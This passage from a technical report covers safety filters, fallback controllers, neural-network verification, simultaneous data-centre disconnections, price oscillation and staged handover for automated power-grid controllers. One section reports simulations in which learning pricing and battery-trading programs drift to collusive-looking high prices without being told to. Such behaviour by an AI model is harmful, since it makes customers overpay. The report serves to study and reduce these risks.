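A shield's check of a command is only as accurate as its estimate of the system's current state. If one circuit of a line has failed and the estimate still shows both in service, the shield will approve 100 MW on a line that can now carry only 80 MW. The shield needs its own reading of the line's status to catch an error that the controller has also made.

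A shield that looks only one step ahead can approve a series of actions that leads to a violation it could have prevented. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) distinguishes states that meet all the limits now from those in which a given controller will keep meeting them. Suppose a battery holds 10 MWh and has to supply 5 MW for three hours. It is within its limits now but will be empty after two hours. A shield that simulates only five minutes ahead will approve every step until the battery is almost empty. Looking further ahead would reveal the problem sooner, but it takes more computing time and relies more on forecasts. The competition controller of Krame Kadurha and colleagues looked ten minutes ahead and still failed to keep the grid running in some weeks.

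The action that a shield substitutes for a rejected one must also be safe. Many shields default to taking no action, which is sensible when the controller proposes to disconnect a healthy line but may be the most dangerous choice when another line is already overloaded.

### Barrier conditions

A barrier condition restricts how quickly a system may approach a limit. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) defines a system as safe if it never enters an unsafe state after starting in a permitted one. A barrier condition ensures this by constraining each step. For example, if the margin to the limit is positive now and each step must preserve at least half of the remaining margin, the margin never reaches zero.

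Suppose a room must stay below 27°C. It gains 0.6°C of heat per step, and the cooling can remove up to 1.0°C per step. The margin is 27 minus the current temperature, so

next margin = margin − heat gain + cooling

The filter requires the next margin to be at least half the present one, which gives

cooling ≥ heat gain − ½ × margin

At 26.8°C the margin is 0.2, so the filter requires cooling of at least 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. If the controller proposes 0.7, the filter passes it unchanged. If it proposes 0.2, the filter raises it to 0.5, and the room warms to 26.9°C. A check that only compared the next temperature with the limit would accept any cooling above 0.4, which could leave almost no margin.

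But the filter's model can be wrong. If the true heat gain is 0.9, cooling of 0.5 lets the room reach 27.2°C, and the guarantee fails. A filter designed for a gain of 0.9 requires cooling of 0.8 and keeps the room within the limit. The table assumes that the controller always proposes too little cooling, so the filter sets the amount at every step.

| Gain the filter plans for | True gain | Cooling required at 26.8°C | Next temperature | Temperature in the long run |
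|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 26.9°C | Just below 27.0°C |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 27.2°C | 27.6°C |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 26.9°C | Just below 27.0°C |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 26.6°C | 26.4°C |

In the second row, the room does not recover after the first violation. It keeps warming until it reaches 27.6°C, the temperature at which the filter's formula requires 0.9 of cooling.

### What the guarantee assumes

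The guarantee rests on three assumptions: a bounded model error, enough physical control and a correctly stated limit.

A bound on the model error must cover the worst heat gain, not just the usual one, and any sensor error. If the thermometer reads 0.2°C too low, a room that appears to be at 26.8°C has already reached the limit. Past data can suggest a bound, but a crowded room on the hottest day on record may exceed it.

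The equipment cannot stop the room from warming when the heat gain exceeds 1.0. With a gain of 1.2, the room warms by 0.2°C per step even at full cooling, so from 26.0°C it reaches the limit in five steps. No filter can hold the limit for long at that gain, but a good one can delay the breach. Suppose the gain stays at 1.2 for nine steps and the room starts at 25.0°C. Full cooling from the first step would keep the room at or below 26.8°C. The filter described above would accept cooling of only 0.2 in the first step, because the room is still 2°C below the limit. After three steps at the minimum cooling the filter accepts, the room would be at 26.75°C and the filter would require cooling of 1.075, which the equipment cannot deliver. The designer has to calculate the margin from future heat gain as well as the present temperature.

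Kushwaha and Biron's list of the field's open problems includes deadlock, in which the filter keeps the system safe but stops it from making progress, and cases where the filter runs out of permitted actions. Some designs let the filter break a limit, with a penalty, when nothing else is possible, which makes the limit soft.

A filter also enforces the limits people set, even when they are wrong. A limit of 27°C on a server room's average temperature does not protect a rack in a hot corner. *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) gives the example of a grid controller that, in tests, sometimes shuts down power stations when demand is high. If engineers respond by forbidding shutdowns above a certain level of demand, that rule could block an emergency shutdown of failing equipment. Badly set limits also did harm in the Iberian blackout, when some plants disconnected because their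 protection thresholds were lower than the rules required.

### Switching to a fallback controller

A fallback switch leaves the main controller in charge until a monitor detects trouble, then hands control to a simpler controller that engineers trust. The trigger may be a missing command, an outdated state estimate, a reading close to a limit or conditions outside the operating envelope.

Control has to pass to the fallback while the fallback can still keep the system safe. Suppose the room's main cooling stops and the backup unit takes two steps to start. If the room gains 0.6°C per step, it warms by 1.2°C before the backup has any effect, so the switch has to happen before the room reaches 25.8°C. If the gain could be 0.9°C per step, that threshold drops to 25.2°C. A switch set to 26.8°C would come too late even with a perfectly reliable backup.

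The main controller needs a separate threshold for resuming control, such as 24.5°C, or the two controllers could alternate every few minutes. Engineers can also require a person to switch the main controller back on, as Trane did in the BCOOLER trials.

Hussain and colleagues use a learned version of this switch. One set of neural networks proposes actions meant to perform well, and another set, the recourse policies, proposes safer ones. A classifier trained on the results of past actions scores the first proposal. If the score is negative, the system carries out the recourse action without scoring it.

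The guarantee is statistical. Hussain and colleagues show that, if every recourse action would itself receive a passing score, the chance of an unsafe step cannot exceed the classifier's true error rate on the actions carried out. With an error rate of 1 percent and a decision every three minutes, that bound would still allow nearly five unsafe decisions a day. In unfamiliar conditions, the error rate may rise and the recourse policies are likely to be less reliable. A fallback based on fixed rules would be less capable in ordinary conditions, but engineers could test it more thoroughly.

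### Verifying a neural network in advance

Offline verification examines the neural network before anyone installs it, whereas the checks described so far work while the controller is running. The engineer states a range of inputs, such as every load between 60 and 100 percent of its usual value, and a limit on the output. The verifier then tries either to prove that no input in the range breaks the limit or to find one that does. It can also calculate an upper bound on the worst violation, as in Giraud and colleagues' study of dispatch networks.

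Most verifiers start by calculating the lowest and highest value that each neuron can take. Suppose a neural network sets a generator's output to 95 MW, plus neuron 1, minus neuron 2, and both neurons always equal the same input, which lies between 0 and 10 MW. The output is then always 95 MW. A verifier that bounds each neuron separately can show only that the output lies between 85 and 105 MW, so it cannot prove that the output stays within a limit of 100 MW. If it splits the input range in half and checks each half separately, the bounds tighten to 90 and 100 MW, which is enough to prove it.

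Splitting takes a lot of computation when there are many inputs, because halving the range of each additional input doubles the number of pieces. The leading verifiers therefore get tighter bounds by tracking how neurons depend on one another, and split only where those bounds are still too loose.

Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. The largest neural network in the 2026 round had 138 million parameters, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. It classifies images, and the competition included 18 questions about it. Some of the questions about this network involve changing only a single pixel, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A proof of that kind provides little evidence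 of how the network behaves over a wide range of inputs.

The neural networks for optimal power flow were much smaller, with between 4,000 and 680,000 parameters and 22 to 402 inputs. In the task Kaulen and colleagues describe, the verifier starts from a pattern of demand with a known safe dispatch and lets the loads vary around it. It has to show that the worst violation of the power balance, line limits, generator limits or voltage limits stays below a threshold. The 2026 competition had 69 such questions and allowed an average of ten minutes for each.

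In the main part of the competition, the best tool found either a proof or a violation for 3,164 of 3,373 questions, or 94 percent. That rate covers many kinds of neural network, so it does not show how well the tools handle power flow. It also depends on how hard the organisers make the questions. In a separate test of image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, the same tool reached no answer within 1,000 seconds in 5 percent of 60,000 cases, and in 14 percent of cases for one of the networks. A network may still be safe when the tool reaches no answer, but the operator has no proof that it is.

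The verifiers can be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools each gave between 1 and 955 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The developer of the tool with 955 such answers attributes its poor performance partly to a late software bug. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like verifiers to produce proofs of safety that others can check. Dalrymple's proposal for critical infrastructure also includes a separate proof-checker. When he wrote it, he headed a £59 million programme on safety guarantees at the British research agency ARIA.

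He argues that testing can cover only a tiny fraction of possible situations, which is a good reason to want proofs. But he accepts that a proof applies only while the real system matches the mathematical model, and says operators should continuously check that it does. In the dispatch networks described earlier, a single failed line would mean the system no longer matched the model, so the proof would no longer apply.

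The controller's size matters less for a filter, because the filter checks a single action rather than everything the controller might do. This makes filters especially useful for language models, because they can be so large. Qwen3.6-27B, the smallest model in the *PowerDAG* test, has about 27 billion parameters, roughly 200 times as many as the largest neural network in the competition.

### Experiments on power networks

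*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tests a shield in Grid2Op, the simulator used in the grid-control competitions. The shield simulates each action one step ahead and blocks the action if any line would exceed 98 percent of its limit. In the stress test, Malik disconnected a line on a 14-bus grid and ran each controller for up to 200 steps, or about 17 hours. In the hierarchical controller, a learned policy chooses a general change to the network, and a lower layer checks the change before carrying it out.

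| Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak line loading | Average actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, no shield | 50 | 121% | – |
| Learned, with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Hierarchical, with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

Adding the shield to the ordinary learned controller tripled its survival time. Malik does not count violations, but an average peak of 114 percent means that overloads occurred even with the shield. This contradicts the paper's claim that the shield enforces safety at all times. Losing the line had probably already overloaded others. Blocking a harmful action does not relieve an existing overload, and according to the paper's appendix, the shield takes no action in place of the one it blocks.

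The hierarchical controller did much better, but the shield can't have contributed much directly, since it blocked only one action in every four runs. According to the appendix, the controllers could only disconnect a line or do nothing. Many disconnections make matters worse, so a controller that never acts would have been an important baseline, but the results do not include one.

On a larger grid, every controller survived all 200 steps, including the ordinary learned controller without a shield. That controller's average peak loading was 88 percent, against 87 percent for the hierarchical controller with a filter, so the filter had little to prevent. The paper's results are best treated as preliminary, because it gives this grid 118 buses but only 59 lines, too few to connect them, and it still contains a note about replacing two figures.

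Hussain and colleagues provide better evidence, though it also comes from simulation. They used a standard local network of 123 buses whose three phases carry unequal loads. Three soft open points adjusted the power flows every three minutes to balance the phases. The disturbances were changes in demand and solar output, based on recordings from eight days kept out of the training data. Voltages had to stay within 3 percent of their nominal value.

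The controller let a voltage leave this range in about two of 3,840 decisions (0.05 percent), with a maximum deviation of 0.4 percent of nominal voltage. Hussain and colleagues also scored each method by multiplying the size of its violations by their frequency. Their controller scored 0.006, while the four other learned controllers scored between 0.076 and 35.

All five controllers used the same projection, so the projection cannot explain the difference between them. The best one also trained with the safety classifier and the recourse policies, imitated solutions from a conventional optimiser and used a more detailed forecast of its future rewards. The comparison does not separate these effects. It also does not measure what the switch to recourse actions adds after training, since the trained controller can also run without it.

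### The cost of caution

A common objection to safety filters is that they make a controller too conservative. Hussain and colleagues, for example, say that barrier methods often restrict a controller so much that it cannot explore properly during training.

Their results suggest that safety does not have to reduce performance much. The conventional optimiser scored an average of 0.989 for keeping the network balanced. Their controller had the fewest and smallest violations and also the highest average score of the learned controllers, 0.957, which is 3.2 percent below the optimiser's. The other learned controllers were 5 to 6 percent below the optimiser. The score measures voltage and balance, not money, so the gap does not translate directly into higher bills.

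Hao and colleagues found a smaller gap in a simulation of emergency braking. Their controller could stay within the limits from every starting state they tested, and it performed on average 1.05 percent worse than the optimum. Their method builds safety into training instead of filtering actions afterwards, and a car is much simpler than a grid, but the result is still useful evidence that a controller can stay within its limits and perform close to the optimum.

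In the room example, planning for a gain of 0.9 instead of 0.6 raises the required cooling at 26.8°C from 0.5 to 0.8, or by 60 percent, but the increase is temporary if the true gain stays at 0.6. The room then settles at 26.4°C, where the filter requires 0.6 of cooling per step, the same amount needed to hold the room just below 27°C. The lasting effect is a slightly cooler room, which in practice gains a little more heat from outside.

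A grid operator can compare the cost of a margin with the cost of the outages it prevents. In the two-generator example, holding the line to 95 MW instead of 100 costs $150 an hour (2.5 percent of the total cost), or $1.3 million a year. If customers value a lost megawatt-hour at $10,000, cutting off all 150 MW for an hour costs $1.5 million. The margin would pay for itself if it prevented one such outage about every 14 months. If outages are much rarer than that, the operator could apply the margin only in storms and heatwaves, when the model's errors are likely to be largest.

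Engineers can also reduce how often the filter has to intervene by improving the controller behind it. In Malik's stress test, the shield blocked about 15 percent of the ordinary learned controller's actions, which suggests that the controller had not learned to handle the loss of a line. Hussain and colleagues reward their controller during training for proposals that the safety classifier rates highly, so that it relies less on correction. Without such a reward, a controller trained behind a filter may learn to propose extreme actions, because the filter always brings them back within the limits.

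### Objectives that a filter cannot correct

A filter enforces limits but does not correct a bad objective. A battery that charges from coal power and displaces gas power can raise emissions each day while staying within every limit on its charge, voltage and power, so the filter will not block any of its actions.

People can sometimes address a harm that the controller ignores by setting a limit on it. Capping how far any home may cool during an interruption protects households in draughty houses, whatever the controller is minimising. Limits work less well for a harm such as emissions, where every tonne matters. A controller that minimises cost under a daily cap of 100 tonnes will emit all 100 instead of 60 if the other 40 save money.

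A filter also cannot make a poor controller perform well. When Malik ran the shield with randomly chosen actions and no forced outages, the grid lasted an average of only 102 of the 200 steps.

A bad objective also makes errors in the filter more harmful. If the room's controller minimises cooling and ignores comfort, it will keep the temperature as high as the filter allows. If the true heat gain is 0.9 and the filter plans for 0.6, the room will settle at 27.6°C. A controller that aims for 25°C and responds to the thermometer would increase the cooling long before the room neared the limit, so the filter's error would have no effect.

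## Many automated controllers acting at once

A safety filter checks the actions of one controller, but an action that is harmless by itself can be dangerous if thousands of other controllers take it in the same minute. Controllers may act at the same time because they follow the same signal, contain the same rule for responding to a disturbance, or react to what the others have just done.

### Devices that follow the same signal

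Suppose 100,000 homes each have a 7 kW car charger that starts when the night tariff begins at midnight. Each charger is safe for the wiring of its own house, but together they add 700 MW of demand at once. This affects the grid's frequency much as the failure of a large generator would. Governors and reserves can handle it, but the grid would use part of its reserve every night on a predictable event, and would have less left if a generator failed a minute later.

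A random delay removes the jump. If each charger waits for a random time between zero and ten minutes, about 10,000 chargers start in each minute and demand rises by about 70 MW a minute. With so many chargers, the rise in any one minute will typically be within 1 MW of that figure. The chargers don't need to communicate with each other or with a control centre.

The delay slows the rise but does not lower the peak. If each car charges for two hours, all 100,000 are charging at once from ten past midnight until two o'clock. Spreading the start times over eight hours instead would keep demand at about 175 MW for most of the night. A short delay also does little to protect a street's transformer, because fifty chargers on one street will together draw 350 kW whether they start within a second or within ten minutes of each other.

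Britain's smart charge-point regulations of 2021 made random delays compulsory for new home and workplace chargers. The default delay is up to ten minutes. This limit can be extended remotely to 30 minutes, and the owner can cancel the delay. In the example above, a random delay of up to 30 minutes would reduce the rise to about 23 MW a minute.

Tariffs have produced new peaks in practice. In the EV Project, a large American charging trial of the early 2010s, home charging in San Francisco and San Diego jumped at midnight, when cheaper rates began. Default thermostat settings can have a similar effect. Lee and Zhang (2022), in *Unintended consequences of smart thermostats in the transition to electrified heating*, found from records of homes in New York State that many thermostats turned the heating up at about the same time in the morning. They calculated the resulting electricity peak for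 homes with electric heating rather than measuring it. Evidence on home batteries is thinner. Some Californian batteries charged overnight, apparently because of a cheap rate for electric cars, but the published figures measure their emissions, not the peak they caused.

### Data centres that disconnect together

Many data centres can disconnect from the grid at once without a shared market signal because they have similar protection rules. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes how this happened on 10 July 2024 in an area of Virginia with many data centres.

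At about seven in the evening, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a short circuit. Relays correctly disconnected the line within a fraction of a second. Most short circuits on overhead lines are brief, so an automatic device then switches the line back on. This fault was permanent, and each attempt caused another short circuit. The device made three attempts from each end of the line. The first attempts from the two ends coincided, so together with the original fault they caused six voltage dips for nearby customers in 82 seconds. During each dip, the voltage fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal for less than a tenth of a second.

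Data centres protect their servers from such dips with batteries or flywheels. Many also count the dips. Under the typical rule, three dips within a minute cause the site to switch to its backup supply and stay there until someone reconnects it by hand. The table applies that rule to the recorded times.

| Voltage dip | Seconds after the first | Dips in the past minute |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 |
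| Second | 0.5 | 2 |
| Third | 15.9 | 3 |
| Fourth | 21.3 | 4 |
| Fifth | 76.2 | 2 |
| Sixth | 81.7 | 2 |

The data centres' own equipment disconnected about 1,500 MW of demand from the grid, which the grid's operators had not anticipated. About 1,260 MW of this disconnected at the third dip and did not return for hours. The frequency rose to 60.047 hertz and the voltage to 7 percent above normal. Neither was dangerous, but operators switched off capacitors to bring the voltage down.

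Both rules were reasonable, because switching a line back on usually restores service quickly and three dips in a minute are good reason to expect a longer outage. The loss came from the combination. If the device had waited just over a minute before its second round of attempts, as it nearly did before its third, no site with the typical setting would have counted three dips. NERC therefore advises grid companies to consider such loads when they configure automatic reclosing. A longer wait does, however, keep the line out of service longer after an ordinary lightning strike.

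Sites with ordinary battery systems and no counting rule moved back to the grid soon after each dip, but those with a flywheel and diesel engine typically had to be reconnected by hand after a single dip. A grid operator therefore needs to know the equipment and settings at each site, which belong to the customer, to predict how much demand will disappear.

Reconnection can also cause problems if many sites return at once. Bringing back 1,260 MW at 20 MW a minute takes about an hour, which generators can easily follow. The same load returning in one step would be a larger shock than the 100,000 car chargers.

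### The larger event of July 2026

A similar event in February 2025 also removed about 1,500 MW of demand. On 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia out of service, and data centres drawing about 3,800 MW disconnected. PJM, the regional grid operator, said this was the largest such event in its history.

The relays again isolated the fault correctly. A first group of data centres, using 2,970 MW, switched to backup. This raised the voltage, which caused a second group, using 1,099 MW, to switch as well. Total demand in PJM's region fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW. This fall is smaller than the two groups' combined use, but the findings are preliminary. PJM brought the area control error back within its limit in nine minutes, well inside the 30 allowed.

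The second group was responding to a voltage rise caused by other data centres, not to the original fault. In the 2025 Iberian blackout, power plants that disconnected similarly raised the voltage for those still connected. A study that simulates the fault and counts the sites sensitive to a voltage dip would have missed this group, because its sites responded to a high-voltage limit.

PJM serves about 10,000 MW of large computing loads and forecasts up to 30,000 MW more by 2030. In July 2026, about 38 percent of the existing load dropped off the grid. If the total reached 40,000 MW, the same share would be about 15,000 MW. A single fault would probably cause a smaller loss, since a voltage dip is local and the new sites won't all be in Virginia, but the events so far do not show how large the loss could become.

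### What NERC and the regulators now require

The first obstacle was a lack of information. NERC had asked grid companies in 2025 how they dealt with large loads. It evaluated 33,282 MW of operating data-centre load, and grid models could not predict how about 25,504 MW of it, or 77 percent, would behave during a disturbance, according to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*.

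On 4 May 2026, NERC issued an alert at its highest level, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), which sets out seven "essential actions" for grid companies. They should collect each data centre's protection settings and model when it will disconnect and reconnect. They should look for faults that would disconnect enough load to breach the grid's planning limits, and correct the problem where ordinary faults would do so. They should have new sites tested, where possible, with the voltage 10 percent above and below normal. The other actions include installing fault recorders and setting up direct communication between control rooms and data centres. Grid companies had to report their progress by 3 August, but they face no penalty for not taking the actions.

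Cryptocurrency mines are also loads of this kind. NERC (2026) announced a separate review of mines that cut their demand during voltage dips, even when relays had cleared the fault normally.

On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest event, the federal regulator FERC ordered NERC to file mandatory standards for computing loads by the end of the year. NERC must also propose rules for registering the companies responsible for these loads, and file a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027, according to National Law Review's *FERC Directs NERC To File Reliability Standards That Apply To Data Centers* (2026). POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* reports that grid regulators had until then treated such sites mainly as ordinary customers. Generators and transmission owners have had enforceable standards since a 2005 law.

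In October, Walton (2026) reported in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the proposed standards would cover computing loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more, and that they still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators. NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to FERC in November, according to Patel (2026) in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*.

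The most important requirements are minimum "ride-through" limits, which specify the voltages and frequencies that a site must tolerate without disconnecting from the grid. A PJM engineer said in August that the first federal standards would not set these limits, and that he expected them in 2027. Grid operators have started to develop their own rules. On 16 November, PJM (2026) proposed ride-through rules for computing loads of 50 MW or more. They would take effect on 16 January 2027 for new sites, and existing sites would have at least a year to comply. The sites behind the July event could therefore keep their present settings through the summer of 2027. Bell (2026) reports in *Unpacking Texas' New Grid Reliability Rules For Data Centers* that ERCOT is introducing mandatory ride-through requirements in Texas.

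The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, wants any rules to reflect what the equipment can do and not to single out one industry. The point about equipment is fair, because a server cannot run on 25 percent of its normal voltage. But a site can still ride through a brief voltage dip by powering its servers from a battery and then returning them to the grid, as ordinary battery systems already do. This is harder for a site with a flywheel and diesel engine, which may need new controls or new equipment to return automatically. As for singling out one industry, PJM had the same problem with wind and solar plants that disconnected during minor disturbances, and it adopted voluntary ride-through guidelines for them in 2019.

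### Controllers that react to one another

Controllers can also destabilise a system when each one responds to the latest price and the price depends on all of them. Suppose a market balances at 1,000 MW of demand and a price of $50 per megawatt-hour, and every extra 10 MW of demand raises the price by $1. Flexible devices choose their demand for each five-minute period based on the price in the previous period.

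A brief disturbance pushes the price to $60 and then ends. The devices respond by using less in the next interval, even though the disturbance is over. The price then falls too low, so they use too much. What happens next depends on the strength of their combined response.

| Response per $1 change in price | Next interval | The one after | The third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 MW | 950 MW, $45 | 1,025 MW, $52.50 | 987.5 MW, $48.75 |
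| 10 MW | 900 MW, $40 | 1,100 MW, $60 | 900 MW, $40 |
| 15 MW | 850 MW, $35 | 1,225 MW, $72.50 | 662.5 MW, $16.25 |

In the first row, the swings halve each time and the market settles. In the second row, they continue forever. In the third, they grow until a limit, such as the number of devices, stops them from growing further.

The devices in the three rows can be identical. If 50,000 of them respond with 5 MW per dollar, 150,000 respond with 15 MW per dollar. A trial with 50,000 devices would look successful, but the same software would cause growing swings once it ran on 150,000. Nobody could detect this problem by testing a single device, however thoroughly.

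One remedy is to slow the response. If every device in the third row moved only halfway from its present demand to its target level, each swing would be a quarter the size of the one before. Another is to let devices submit bids stating how much they would use at each price. The market can then find the price that balances supply and demand before any device acts, so none has to respond to an old price. This takes more communication than publishing a price, and each device has to follow the result.

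### Bidding programs that learn to keep prices high

Sellers' controllers can also react to one another, and the concern is that prices then settle at a high level. Suppose two generators can each supply 100 MW at a cost of $30 per megawatt-hour, demand is 100 MW, and the market caps bids at $60. If both bid $60, they share the demand and each earns $1,500 an hour above its costs. If one bids $59, it sells all 100 MW and earns $2,900 in that hour. But if its rival responds by bidding $30 for the next three hours, neither earns anything above its costs in that time. Over the four hours, the generator that undercut its rival earns $2,900, compared with $6,000 if both had kept bidding $60.

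A program that takes account of recent prices and future profit could learn by trial and error to keep prices above the competitive level, even if its owner only instructs it to maximise profit. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano and colleagues (2020) simulated such programs in a simple market, though not an electricity market. The programs reached prices above the competitive level without communicating. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the others cut theirs too, and prices then climbed back.

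Abada and Lambin (2023) found a similar result for batteries in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* The programs controlling a few simulated batteries each learned, using only past prices and their own profits, to trade in a way that looked collusive. Abada and Lambin suggest that this may result from poor exploration rather than a clever strategy. A program may try a competitive action early on, while its rivals are still acting largely at random, get a bad result and never try it again. Customers pay too much in either case, but the explanation affects the remedy. Behaviour that comes from poor exploration may disappear if the programs have to keep trying alternatives, and the simulations suggest that a regulator could improve the outcome by intervening while the programs learn.

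There are good reasons to doubt that these simulations apply to real markets. The programs often need hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. Half a million rounds would take almost five years in a market that clears every five minutes and 57 years in an hourly one, although a company could train its program in a simulator first. The simulated programs also face only a few, usually identical, rivals in a market that hardly changes, whereas a real generator faces new competitors, failed lines and changing fuel prices. On the other hand, high prices are easier to sustain in electricity markets because the same sellers bid against each other every few minutes and most customers do not respond to the price.

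The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad and colleagues (2024) found that where two stations competed, margins rose if both appeared to have adopted pricing software, but not if only one had. The researchers had to infer who used the software from how prices moved. No comparable result seems to exist for a working electricity market. It would be difficult to obtain because prices there also rise with scarcity, expensive fuel or the ordinary market power of a large seller, and outsiders rarely know which bids come from learning programs. A market monitor can still compare each generator's offers with its estimated costs, whether a person or a program chose the offers.

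### RAND's simulation of operators with more options

*AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, simulates what happens as AI spreads among the companies that use a grid. It adapts an earlier model with two kinds of operator. Generators decide how much power to produce, and aggregators, which buy on behalf of groups of customers, decide how much demand to serve. Every operator's payoff includes a large penalty for any mismatch between total supply and total demand. Social welfare is the benefit to the aggregators minus both the cost of generation and the penalty.

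In each step, the model cuts some operators off from communication at random, then selects one operator to reconsider its choice. If that operator still has a connection, it picks action a with

probability = exp(T × payoff of a) ÷ Σ exp(T × payoff of each available action)

T determines how strongly the operator favours the best action. A bad action is unlikely but never impossible.

In the main experiment, AI-enabled operators can choose any possible action, while the others can choose only actions close to their current one. Tapia and colleagues tested cases with one, three, six, ten or twelve AI-enabled operators of each kind, and cases with six of one kind only. They ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps for each case.

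| Choices available | What happened to welfare |
|---|---|
| Few operators have every action | Slow rise towards the maximum, reaching about −15,000 |
| Many operators have every action | Fast rise, but more and more runs fell to about −4,500,000 |
| All operators have only nearby actions | Stable at about −970,000 |

*Welfare is in the model's own units, and its highest value is near zero.*

With only a few AI-enabled operators, welfare rose steadily. As their number grew, the simulations reached maximum welfare sooner, but more runs drifted away from it towards a much worse equilibrium. In the researchers' replication of the original model, no run that settled there recovered. The paper is inconsistent about how many AI-enabled operators give the best balance. Its text refers in one place to six of each kind, but the chart it cites shows three.

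The operators struggled to correct large mistakes. If an aggregator suddenly drops a lot of demand, the next operator to act may be a generator that can reduce its output only slightly, and it may also make a mistake of its own. Operators limited to nearby actions made small mistakes, which the others could correct.

When Tapia and colleagues limited the AI-enabled operators to nearby actions too, but kept their other advantages, welfare became stable again. It was well below the level reached with a few unrestricted operators, but far above the worse equilibrium. In this model, limiting every operator prevents the worst outcome but loses most of the benefit.

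The other uses of AI did not cause the drift. In separate tests, AI-enabled operators got more frequent turns, lost their connection half as often, or were more likely to pick the best action. Each time, welfare rose to a stable level.

The result depends heavily on how the model represents mistakes. Suppose the best action has a payoff of 10, all the others have a payoff of 5, and T is 1. An operator with four alternatives picks the best action 97 percent of the time, but one with 99 alternatives does so only 60 percent of the time, because many small chances of a mistake add up. A real optimiser would not choose at random like this, but it could still do worse with more options if its estimates contain errors, because of the optimiser's curse. The finding is therefore about unrestricted choice combined with error, and would apply equally to a person with the same freedom.

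Tapia and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their paper has not had formal peer review and covers one model and one algorithm. They could not fully reproduce the original model's results, and they say differences in code, starting conditions or parameters may explain this. Their version had a maximum near zero that the original did not report, and the main finding is about runs that leave this maximum. The model also has no overloaded lines or cascading failures. Because only one operator changes its choice at a time, it cannot represent thousands of chargers or dozens of data centres acting in the same second.

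The paper recommends human oversight, limits on the range of AI decisions, or using AI where an error would have little effect. These are sensible precautions, but the simulation is weak evidence for any particular limit on how many operators should use AI.

### What coordinated demand can contribute

The same devices that accidentally cause a peak by acting together can prevent one when someone coordinates them. RAND's earlier model of a cold week in Europe showed higher reserves and lower costs when software adjusted heating and cooling in large buildings. That model and the game described above support different conclusions because the model estimates what well-coordinated control could achieve, while the game examines operators who each pursue their own payoff.

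The 100,000 car chargers show where the benefit comes from. Each car needs two hours of charging at some point in a ten-hour night, and together the cars need 1,400 MWh. Suppose cheap plants have 200 MW to spare at $20 per megawatt-hour, and any power beyond that costs $60 per megawatt-hour.

| | All start at midnight | Spread evenly over the night |
|---|---|---|
| Highest demand from charging | 700 MW | 140 MW |
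| Cost of the energy | $68,000 | $28,000 |
| Demand available to pause in an emergency | 700 MW for two hours, then none | About 140 MW for most of the night |

The last row matters for reserves because pausing 140 MW of charging helps the grid as much as starting a 140 MW generator, and it can happen within seconds. The cars must still be ready by morning, so the coordinator cannot pause charging indefinitely and has less room to delay it towards the end of the night.

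Coordination also creates a new risk, because a company that controls all 100,000 chargers can switch 700 MW with one command. A software fault or an intruder could therefore cause the jump that the schedule was meant to avoid. Random delays built into the chargers would still protect the grid, provided the company's software cannot disable the delays. But a charger that provides emergency reserve has to respond quickly, so a sensible design would let it stop at once and make it wait a random time before starting again.

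## Handing over control: trial stages, human override and legal duties

Some faults, such as the growing swings among 150,000 price-following devices, appear only once controllers are in real use, so an operator needs to hand over control gradually and be able to take it back. The UK government's *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026) lists staged deployment, shadow operation and a progressive transfer of responsibility as key considerations where AI takes on critical roles. It sets no criteria for them and asks the industry how to stage autonomy safely.

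### The stages and the evidence for each

| Stage | What the controller does | Evidence for moving on | Reasons to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline test | Acts on recorded data and in a simulator | Stays within limits in simulated emergencies and does better than the existing controller | It breaks a limit, or its savings depend on an error in the simulator |
| Shadow running | Receives live data, but software only logs its decisions | Engineers can explain its disagreements with the existing controller | Unexplained decisions, or predictions that get worse over time |
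| Advice | Recommends actions to an operator | Results improve, and operators catch errors planted in drills | Operators approve the planted errors |
| Narrow control | Acts alone on a few devices within tight limits | Measured savings against the old controller, and successful takeover drills | A broken limit, a failed takeover or more frequent corrections by the safety filter |
| Wider control | Acts on more devices or over a wider range | The same evidence again at each extension | The same reasons, or a change in the equipment or in nearby controllers |

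Offline tests can cover storms, failed lines and faulty meters that may never occur during a live trial. *AI risks for energy networks*, from the British innovation centre Energy Systems Catapult, argues that managing risk across the whole system will require realistic simulations and tests of AI in operational use.

Shadow running reveals practical faults, such as late or missing readings, that clean recorded data can hide. If a new controller makes a decision every five minutes and chooses differently from the existing one 4 percent of the time, engineers have about 12 differences a day to examine. But the existing controller still determines what happens next. Suppose it saves 40 MWh in a battery for the evening, while the new controller would have sold that energy at noon. At six o'clock the new controller proposes discharging 40 MWh, which looks sensible in the log even though it would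 no longer have that energy. Engineers therefore also need a simulation that carries the new controller's own choices forward through the day.

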